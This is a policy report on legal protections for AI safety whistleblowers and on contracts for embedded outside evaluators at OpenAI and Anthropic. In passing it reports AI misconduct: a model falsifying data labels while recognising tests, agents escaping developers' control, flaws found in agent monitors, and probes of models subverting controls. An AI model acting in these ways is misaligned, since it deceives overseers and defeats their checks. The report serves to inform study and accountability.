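SB 53 protects reports to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Employees can also use a whistleblower hotline run by the Attorney General. The law does not list journalists, outside evaluators, or the Office of Emergency Services as protected recipients, although that office receives the companies' own incident reports. An employee who suspected a violation could still go to that office under section 1102.5, which covers reports to any government agency.

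A developer may not make or enforce a contract that prevents a covered employee from making one of these reports. An NDA therefore cannot block a report to the Attorney General, but it can still bar a disclosure to a newspaper. SB 53 also forbids contracts that prevent disclosures protected by section 1102.5.

The law is less clear on trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not apply when an employer acts against an employee for breaching trade secret confidentiality. SB 53 has no such exception, which suggests that Larkfield could not fire a tester for giving the Attorney General a report that contained a secret training method. But SB 53 does not grant immunity from trade secret claims. If the tester reported a danger without suspecting any violation of law, Larkfield could still try to sue under the federal statute, because a state cannot cancel a federal claim. The tester could argue that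 the lawsuit was illegal retaliation. No court appears to have decided the point, and a lawyer would probably advise the tester to identify a suspected violation and include it in the report.

The public would learn little from such a report. California exempts employees' reports from public records requests, though officials may share them with the same recipients as the companies' incident reports. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish anonymised, aggregated information about employees' reports each year.

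### Anonymous channels and lawsuits

Each large developer must give covered employees a way to report concerns to the company anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any officer or director accused in the report. Anonymity may still offer little protection in practice. If only three people at Larkfield have seen a test result, a report about it nearly identifies its author.

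An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. They must first show that their protected report more likely than not contributed to the employer's action. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This demanding standard matters because companies rarely say that they fired someone for raising a concern.

A dismissal at OpenAI in January 2026 shows why employees want such a rule. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to the issues she raised. Outsiders cannot tell who is right. SB 53's burden of proof would make OpenAI's explanation easier to test in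 court, but only if her objections concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53. Concerns about child safety would seldom meet either condition.

Courts can also order temporary relief before a case ends. The employee must show reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether the employer's conduct would deter other staff from using their rights. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. SB 53's civil penalties apply to failures to publish, report or follow a framework, but not to retaliation, so enforcement of the protections against retaliation depends largely on employees who are willing to sue.

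### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Grassley, who co-wrote the trade secret immunity, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would bar employers from dismissing, demoting, threatening, blacklisting or harassing a person for lawfully reporting an "AI security vulnerability or AI violation" (U.S. Congress, 2025). Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that the bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors, who must act in good faith but need not prove that anyone broke the law.

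The bill defines danger more broadly than SB 53. It protects reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. Sayidali and colleagues point out that courts have not read this long-standing federal standard as requiring a catastrophe. A Larkfield tester could use the bill to report that the model disables monitoring in hospitals, even if no single failure would injure 50 people.

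According to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill protects internal reports and reports to regulators, the Justice Department or Congress. It does not protect disclosures to the press or to a private evaluator. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, wants the bill to also protect public disclosures when other reports have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious.

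An employer could not use an NDA to make workers give up their rights under the bill. PolicyRisk notes that the bill would also invalidate contracts requiring arbitration of disputes over those rights. AIWI also wants a rule, modelled on the SEC's Rule 21F-17, banning agreements that discourage reporting. Without one, a company could keep an intimidating NDA in place, and an employee would have no claim until the company punished somebody.

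The bill also creates no separate immunity from trade secret claims, and it protects only a "lawful act". A company might argue that an employee who disclosed a trade secret without immunity did not act lawfully. Congress could prevent this dispute by extending the immunity in section 1833(b) to reports of substantial and specific dangers.

The bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which gave the protections a better chance of a vote. Sayidali and colleagues say the amendment extended the protections to contractors, but the original bill already covers them. A bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

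### The EU Whistleblower Directive

The EU's 2019 directive on whistleblowers prohibits retaliation against people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. The AI Act has been on that list since 2 August 2026. The directive protects employees, former employees, job applicants, and people who work for contractors and suppliers, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach.

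Conduct that defeats the purpose of an EU rule can count as a breach even if it is not strictly unlawful. The AI Act also requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious danger may be committing a breach. Employees who report dangers that break no law therefore have a smaller gap in protection in Europe than in the United States. Some gap remains, partly because the AI Act may exclude some testing done before a model goes on the market. That exclusion is disputed, and an employee who misjudged it could still have had reasonable grounds for the report.

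People can report inside the company or to a public authority. Since November 2025, the EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through an online tool. People can go public if an authority takes no appropriate action in time, usually within three months. They can also go public immediately if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to an authority would lead to retaliation or have little prospect of success.

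The directive is clearer on contracts and trade secrets than either American text. A person is not liable for disclosing information covered by an NDA if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Disclosing a trade secret is lawful under the same condition. Employees cannot sign these rights away, and an employer who dismisses a whistleblower must prove that the dismissal was justified on other grounds.

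However, the directive takes effect through member states' national laws, and an American court is unlikely to apply it to a job in San Francisco. OpenAI's staff in Dublin may therefore have much stronger rights than colleagues in California who work on the same model.

| | SB 53's employee provisions | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not law) | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover a danger that breaks no law? | Only if it results from a catastrophic risk | Yes, if it is substantial and specific | Only if it defeats the purpose of an EU rule |
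| Does it override an NDA? | Yes, for reports to the listed recipients | Partly: an NDA cannot waive the worker's rights | Yes, if disclosure is necessary to reveal a breach |
| Does it cover trade secrets? | Unclear, as it grants no immunity | Unclear, as it grants no immunity | Yes, on the same condition as for NDAs |
| Does it protect public disclosure? | No | No | In some circumstances |
| Does it protect disclosure to a private evaluator? | No | No | No, unless the evaluator runs the company's reporting channel |

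The last row includes an exception because the directive lets companies hire a third party to run their internal reporting channel. An evaluator could take on that role, but its ordinary testing work would not make it the channel's operator.

### What OpenAI and the researchers say

Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni studied whether people can monitor an AI model by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Both also worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, in which Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. Jasmine Wang had helped lead a programme on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

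News broke on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three researchers. The company said its investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). A day later, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) cited reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

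The researchers replied on 8 October in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny that they dealt with outsiders beyond the mandates of their jobs. Each gives a different account:

- Korbak communicated closely with METR because the investigation required it. The company was still developing its policies for such an investigation, and he made every effort to follow them as they stood. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports his statement that OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR.
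- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. He discussed this with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. She later opened a sensitive email by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to end her access.

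The letter also denies that the three leaked information for an article on the technology news site *The Information* about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. It mentions a rumour about a shared memo to the board, which the researchers say OpenAI never raised with them.

OpenAI answered on 9 October that the three had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the company gave no more specific reason. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, and it did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach.

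The two sides disagree about why OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The company cites their handling of information. According to ABC News, Balesni wrote on X that he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests. The two sides also disagree about whether the researchers broke any rule and how clear the rules were. OpenAI has not publicly identified the policies, information or recipients involved, or any resulting harm. It may have good reasons, such as other employees' privacy or the sensitivity of the material, but outsiders cannot check the accusation without these details. The researchers have given a more detailed account, but they are defending their reputations and have not published the messages or documents that would confirm it.

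The timing of the dismissals has made critics suspicious. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), which Koch wrote with two other advocates for AI whistleblowers, notes that Altman endorsed "employee-like access" for independent evaluators on 12 September. Two weeks later, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that committed AI companies to working with an outside auditor or evaluator, and the dismissals followed within days. Koch also reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI said it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", which supports the view that outside contact was the issue. But a company about to give outsiders more access also has a reason to enforce its rules on what staff may tell them.

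### The dismissals under each law

California employers can generally dismiss staff without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is lawful. The researchers would therefore have to connect their dismissals to something the law protects, and proof that they had behaved well would not be enough.

If OpenAI is right about Korbak, he gave METR information that company policy did not allow him to share. METR is not a protected recipient under SB 53 or the federal trade secret immunity. In that case, OpenAI could lawfully dismiss him and might also have a claim for breach of contract, though it has not announced one.

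If Korbak is right, he had permission to share the information, so he neither breached an NDA nor misappropriated a trade secret. But he might still have no claim under SB 53, which protects employees who make the kinds of report it lists and does not cover authorised work with an evaluator. Firing somebody for doing an assigned job may be unfair but legal. His position would be stronger if he had also told a manager about a catastrophic danger and could show that this report contributed to his dismissal, but the letter does not describe one.

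Balesni may be closer to a protected disclosure. By his account, he spoke to board members and executives about models becoming harder to monitor. SB 53 could cover this if he warned them of a catastrophic danger and at least one of them had authority over him. If he could show that the warning contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. He reports that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside organisations, which might help the company because SB 53 does not forbid dismissal for that reason. OpenAI's own stated reason, that he mishandled information, would also be independent of the warning, but the company would have to produce the details it has so far withheld.

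SB 53 would probably not help Wang. She says she opened the email by accident, and OpenAI may regard it as unauthorised access, but in either case opening an email is not reporting a danger. She did report the access problem to the executive, but that problem was a fault in an IT system, not a catastrophic risk.

The federal bill would change little for Korbak or Wang if it were law. It would make Balesni's internal warnings easier to protect, because he would have to show only a substantial and specific danger. It would also bar OpenAI from blacklisting any of the three former employees for a report that the bill protects. SB 53 does not mention former employees.

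A researcher in Korbak's position at a European office could rely on the EU directive only after reporting a breach of the AI Act through one of the directive's channels. Sending the same file to METR would not count as such a report, even though METR might understand the file better than a regulator. If the researcher first told the AI Office and it did nothing for months, the directive could protect a public disclosure. Publishing the file might then be safer for the researcher than sending it privately to an evaluator under an NDA.

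That result is hard to defend as policy. It arose because legislators wrote these laws for people who report their employers to the authorities. They did not anticipate that companies would invite private organisations to investigate them and then disagree with their own staff about how much to share.

### Developments since the dismissals

As of early December 2026, none of the three researchers appears to have sued OpenAI, and no court or agency has announced a finding about the dismissals. California sued the company in November over the Hugging Face breach. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not on SB 53's employee provisions.

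The lawsuit is still relevant to whistleblowers because it describes how little the state learned from the company itself. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. He also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by mid-October, although the two figures may not measure the same thing. The Attorney General's claims have not been proved or disproved in court. If they are accurate, an employee with access to the records could quickly give the state more information than it has obtained through months of subpoenas. SB 53 protects such a report to the Attorney General.

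### Do AI workers stay silent?

The researchers wrote that their dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is plausible, but they can know only what some colleagues have told them. A survey by Movchan Agency offers wider but weaker evidence. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky. For 54%, this had happened more than once. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing equity.

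The headline figure probably overstates how often workers stay silent about serious dangers. The question covered concerns about "safety, capability, or accuracy", so a person who did not correct an exaggerated sales claim would count the same as one who hid a failed safety test. "AI workers" is also a broad category, and the result for the few thousand people at the leading developers could be quite different. Nobody can generalise from these percentages to OpenAI or Anthropic without knowing how many people responded and how the agency found them.

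One reason people gave was fear of an industry blacklist. Blacklisting is hard to prove, and a law that protects a person's current job does little about it. The federal bill names blacklisting and would cover former employees, so it addresses this fear better than SB 53 does. Another reason was concern about equity, which recalls OpenAI's 2024 exit agreements. OpenAI withdrew its threat to cancel vested shares, but an employee who loses a job still loses any unvested shares.

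### The employer's case for strict rules

OpenAI said in October 2026 that it could not do its work "without a high degree of trust". Outside testing also depends on trust. An evaluator such as METR may need access to unpublished models, internal messages and details of security systems. A company will hesitate to provide these if any employee can decide alone to send evaluators more than the company agreed to share. It might let fewer staff meet the evaluators, or stop inviting evaluators at all, and the public would learn less.

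Unapproved sharing can also make the evaluator liable for misappropriation. An evaluator that receives a surprising file must ask whether the company approved sharing it, and may have to return the file or leave it out of its report. Balesni's work raised a further problem, because talks between competing companies can expose several companies' secrets at once.

Safety staff also have unusually dangerous knowledge, such as which tests a model can cheat on and which safeguards are easy to defeat. A well-meaning researcher could remove the names and figures from a document and still leave in a detail that a hostile government or a competitor would want.

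These arguments justify clear rules and an approval process, but they are much less convincing as a defence of rules that staff cannot identify. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which is compatible with everything the company has said about trust. A written list of what METR could see, a named person to decide doubtful cases and a record of each transfer would have protected OpenAI's secrets, given Korbak a defence and made it easier to establish which side is right.

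Legislators could go further and add independent evaluators to the list of protected recipients. The main difficulty is that officials have a legal duty to keep secrets, while a private evaluator's duty usually comes from its contract with the company. Anyone, including a competitor, could also claim to be an evaluator. A state could limit the protection to organisations that it has approved and that accept a legal duty of confidentiality. An employee could then show METR a test result that the company had left out of its investigation. Whether METR could tell anyone else would still depend on its agreement with the company.

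## Outside evaluators inside companies and what they may publish, 2026

In 2026, AI companies began to show outside evaluators much more of their unpublished safety evidence, under contracts that limit what the evaluators can tell anyone else. Typically, the evaluator may publish its conclusions, but the company may remove confidential evidence before publication, so the public can only partly check those conclusions.

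In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to its unpublished systems and records. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic pledged to give them employee-level access and that OpenAI's Sam Altman responded with a similar pledge on 12 September. The "employee-like access" Altman promised has no fixed meaning, but employees can usually read many internal messages and ask a colleague a question without needing permission.

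The White House accord that OpenAI's president signed later that month calls only for companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. A company might keep that promise by hiring an auditor to examine one narrow question. The Associated Press journalists Chan and Huamani (2026) point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. The accord's effect therefore depends mainly on the agreements that companies choose to sign with evaluators.

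### What evaluators could see before the pledges

Many outside tests are too short to support a firm conclusion. Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly work against their developers, had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and could read the model's reasoning on two of them. Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra indicated in writing that it suspected it was being tested. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. Training records might have helped Apollo tell whether the model had become more honest or just better at recognising tests.

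For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, so METR could see exactly what the public version would omit.

METR has also published criticism of a company that gave it access. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Claude model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Part of Anthropic's case was a small staff survey in which the company had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the evidence in the report, but other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded it.

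METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redaction. The February report still relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey results, which shows that a report without redactions can withhold as much as a heavily redacted one. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this material out.

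An evaluator can sometimes keep a company's secrets without weakening its own published case. In early 2026 METR assessed the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would escape their developers' control. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it identifies. METR could not make the same statement about its next major investigation at Anthropic.

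### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on training, computing power, staffing, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. Anthropic also showed METR its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

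This was much more than METR had expected to see, although Anthropic could refuse individual requests. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. METR worked from records and interviews, so the assessment could not reveal behaviour that Anthropic's own tests had missed.

METR published its findings on 5 November. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The finding covers only well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and checkable answers. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

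The main public evidence for this estimate is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to decide which models to include and make an assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks varies. Under other reasonable assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

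*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the released models alone could suggest a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old rate. Scores from newer, unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more plausible. Anthropic let METR publish those scores, which the public would not otherwise have had.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase by October 2026, but it was much less sure of that figure, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have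 to wait for experiments to finish.

### What Anthropic redacted

The contract let Anthropic redact any non-public information from METR's report. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions.

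METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny summarises the withheld items. The table below lists them beside what METR published on the same subjects.

| Subject | What METR published | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Measures of progress | Combined benchmark scores, including scores for unreleased models | Key intermediate measures |
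| Sources of progress | The conclusion that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and a rough estimate of AI's share | Estimates of progress in algorithms |
| Bottlenecks | The conclusion that no obvious obstacle would prevent further acceleration in the next year | Details of possible bottlenecks |
| Future models | A general discussion of where the trend might lead | Details of forecasts |

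Anthropic said it redacted the information because it was confidential and could help other developers speed up. According to Brinsa, co-founder Sam McCandlish likewise argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

That explanation fits the legal idea of a trade secret well. A competitor that knew what was slowing Anthropic down, or which methods had produced the most progress, could save months of research. Anthropic also has a safety argument. If AI companies are already improving their models dangerously fast, publishing these details would increase the danger.

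But the contract covers more than the explanation justifies, because "any non-public information" includes facts with no value to a competitor. SB 53 lets a developer redact its own transparency report only when necessary to protect listed interests, while Anthropic's agreement with METR contained no such test. The redactions may all have been reasonable, but outsiders have to judge them from METR's descriptions, and METR warned that it could not describe some of them clearly without revealing secrets.

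Some of the withheld evidence might have been safe to publish in a less precise form. A detailed account of how Anthropic improved its algorithms would help competitors, but a rough range for the overall rate of improvement might help them very little. Competitors could still learn from the rate alone how much progress is possible, which could encourage them to invest more. Weighing these possibilities requires details that only Anthropic and METR know.

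Anthropic also had some control over which questions METR could answer. The original plan included checking how the company divided its computing power between improving capabilities and working on safety, but Anthropic dropped this check midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed the change, so readers know that the question remains open. Without that disclosure, they would have seen no sign that an analysis was missing, because there was no text to redact.

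### Two versions of Anthropic's August risk report

METR also reviewed what Anthropic wrote about automated R&D in its August 2026 risk report, which has a public and a private version. Both versions discuss whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's research, but they give different impressions.

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. METR considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two".

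The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate, and the company had a reason to think the true figure was lower. But someone who read only that sentence could reasonably have imagined a factor of 1.3 or 1.5. They would not have known that the estimate was close to two, or that Anthropic thought the true figure might be higher.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The difference matters for judging whether Anthropic's warning system worked. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, concluded from the November assessment and Anthropic's safety framework that the company seemed to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

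Anthropic would have a weak trade secret claim over the missing qualification. A competitor learns almost nothing useful from the words "it seems plausible", particularly after Anthropic has announced that AI significantly speeds up its research. Anthropic could have kept the 1.97 figure and the data behind it secret while telling readers that its estimate was close to two and uncertain.

Anthropic let this discrepancy become public in November. The private wording was non-public information, so Anthropic could apparently have removed it from METR's review under the contract. The fact that Anthropic left it in is some evidence that the company did not redact everything embarrassing. But the correction came out about three months after the original report, at a time when METR estimated that models were improving twice as fast as before.

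Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the 186-page public version still revealed many new and sometimes alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose. His opinion of the company improved moderately, on the assumption that it was not "silently omitting the worst of it". METR's access let it test that assumption for one part of the report. It found an omission that changed the section's emphasis but not the conclusion that the immediate risk was low.

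### OpenAI's November pilots

In September, before announcing who its outside assessors would be, OpenAI published four areas for them to examine and seven principles for their work, one of which was time to fix problems before publication (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is reasonable for a security flaw but harder to justify for a finding that engineers cannot fix quickly.

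On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It will look for this during training, in tests and when OpenAI staff use the models.
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can examine saved versions of the model and monitoring records from that run, and it will set its own priorities within the agreed access.
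- Transluce, a nonprofit research organisation, will spend six weeks assessing OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it also plans to publish findings.

Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work is more like a contractor's than an independent assessor's. That does not make it less useful for safety, but the public should not expect an organisation hired to improve a company's models to produce the same kind of report as one that judges them.

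In an earlier exercise, METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI has said publicly that it patched the flaws affecting live systems, but Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified this. It would therefore be useful for contracts with outside evaluators to include a right to return and check repairs.

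### What the contracts allow

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of a pilot's terms. Apollo Research also published its main conditions, in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and a series of social media posts. The table compares both pilots with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo at OpenAI |
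|---|---|---|---|
| Planned or actual access | Eleven weeks with internal data and about 15 interviews | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and past records | Four months with selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| What the company can redact or ask to redact | Any non-public information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
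| What the evaluator can disclose about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended on them | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected the conclusions | How they affect the conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
| A further limit | Anthropic could refuse requests for data | No published results about internal-only models | No published information from employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently |

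Apollo has the best written protection, because OpenAI agreed that a finding should not be redacted just because it is unfavourable. Trade secret law similarly distinguishes competitive harm from reputational harm. But the rule may be hard to enforce, because OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the confidential evidence behind an unfavourable finding, which would leave the finding in the report with less support.

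OpenAI will pay for computing and provide devices and a workspace, but Transluce will not accept payment from OpenAI. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Any company would want this check before letting outsiders read its secrets, but a company could also use it to exclude critics, so it matters whether an evaluator can report a rejection. Transluce has promised to publish a list of the access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, but this promise does not clearly cover rejections of staff.

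The ban on results about internal-only models is the strictest of these limits. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but its public report can cover only released ones. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason for the ban, since test results could reveal what its next product can do. But unreleased models can cause harm. OpenAI attributed most of the Hugging Face breach to a model it had not released. Under Transluce's terms, an evaluator that had discovered that model's tendencies beforehand could not have warned the public. METR's main finding at Anthropic would also have been much weaker if METR could not have published the scores of unreleased models.

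Transluce can give its full, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears appeals about access or redactions. Transluce must first raise a dispute with its contact at OpenAI, and can then escalate it to executives and the committee, or go directly to the committee if that fails. Directors who read an alarming result about an internal model may be able to act on it without revealing secrets. However, they oversee the company being assessed and have no announced duty to tell the public what they learn.

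Apollo's contract has an unusual rule that restricts publishing what OpenAI employees tell it. If an employee says that a monitor was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo cannot publish this unless it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule prevents a casual remark or a mistake from becoming an official finding. A formal procedure like this would have been useful in the dispute over what one of the researchers dismissed in October had told METR. But employees may be less candid if they expect Apollo to ask OpenAI to confirm what they said.

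All three evaluators can tell readers when secrecy has weakened a report. Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. Without it, a company could remove evidence from a report and prevent the evaluator from saying so.

Transluce plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. If other evaluators do the same, readers could more easily compare reports and notice when one evaluator was refused something another received. But AEF-1 is not a law, and following it does not entitle an evaluator to see any particular evidence. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, where an evaluator also needs rules for meeting staff and working on the company's own devices.

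### Is the access deep enough?

Critics quickly compared the pilots with Altman's pledge. "The assessors have very narrow scopes to their access," Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance.

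These limits affect what an assessor can learn. Documents show what a company decided to record, but a conversation with an engineer can reveal that a test was badly designed or that nobody reads a monitor's alerts. An employee is unlikely to volunteer such problems if a manager has to approve the meeting first.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce described its own pilot as a first step and did not consider its access comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with voluntarily choosing credible assessors. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the White House accord but concludes that they do not fulfil Altman's pledge.

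A more serious dispute began in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access the company had intended to give. Chen was also disappointed that Apollo had gone public during discussions, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026).

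The two statements may partly concern different stages of the assessment. OpenAI had announced two stages and promised access to "selected" models and records for the first. If the narrow scope applies only to that stage, Apollo could still receive the rest later. If Meinke is right that it applies to the full assessment, Apollo cannot do the work OpenAI announced, which was to find out whether models had tried to subvert controls during internal use. Records from part of one model's training cannot show this. Nightingale concluded in a memo that the access was insufficient for the claims Apollo was meant to assess.

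Apollo's complaint reached the public within three weeks of the announcement, so its right to explain its limits has some practical value. The reaction to the complaint also shows the downside of using that right. METR noted in its Anthropic assessment that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and other evaluators face the same risk. A company can wait for an agreement to end and then invite a more agreeable assessor.

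Nolan (2026) argued in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. That claim is slightly too strong after METR's November reports, because Anthropic did not write METR's conclusions. But both companies still decide which evaluators get access, what they can see and which evidence they can publish, so the evaluators are independent mostly in what they conclude from the material they receive.

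The best argument for accepting these limits is that companies would otherwise probably give evaluators less access. Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions in METR's assessment but accepts them if the assessment would not have been possible without them. The argument is strongest for training methods and future plans, and weaker for access to employees, because a confidential conversation in itself reveals nothing to a competitor.

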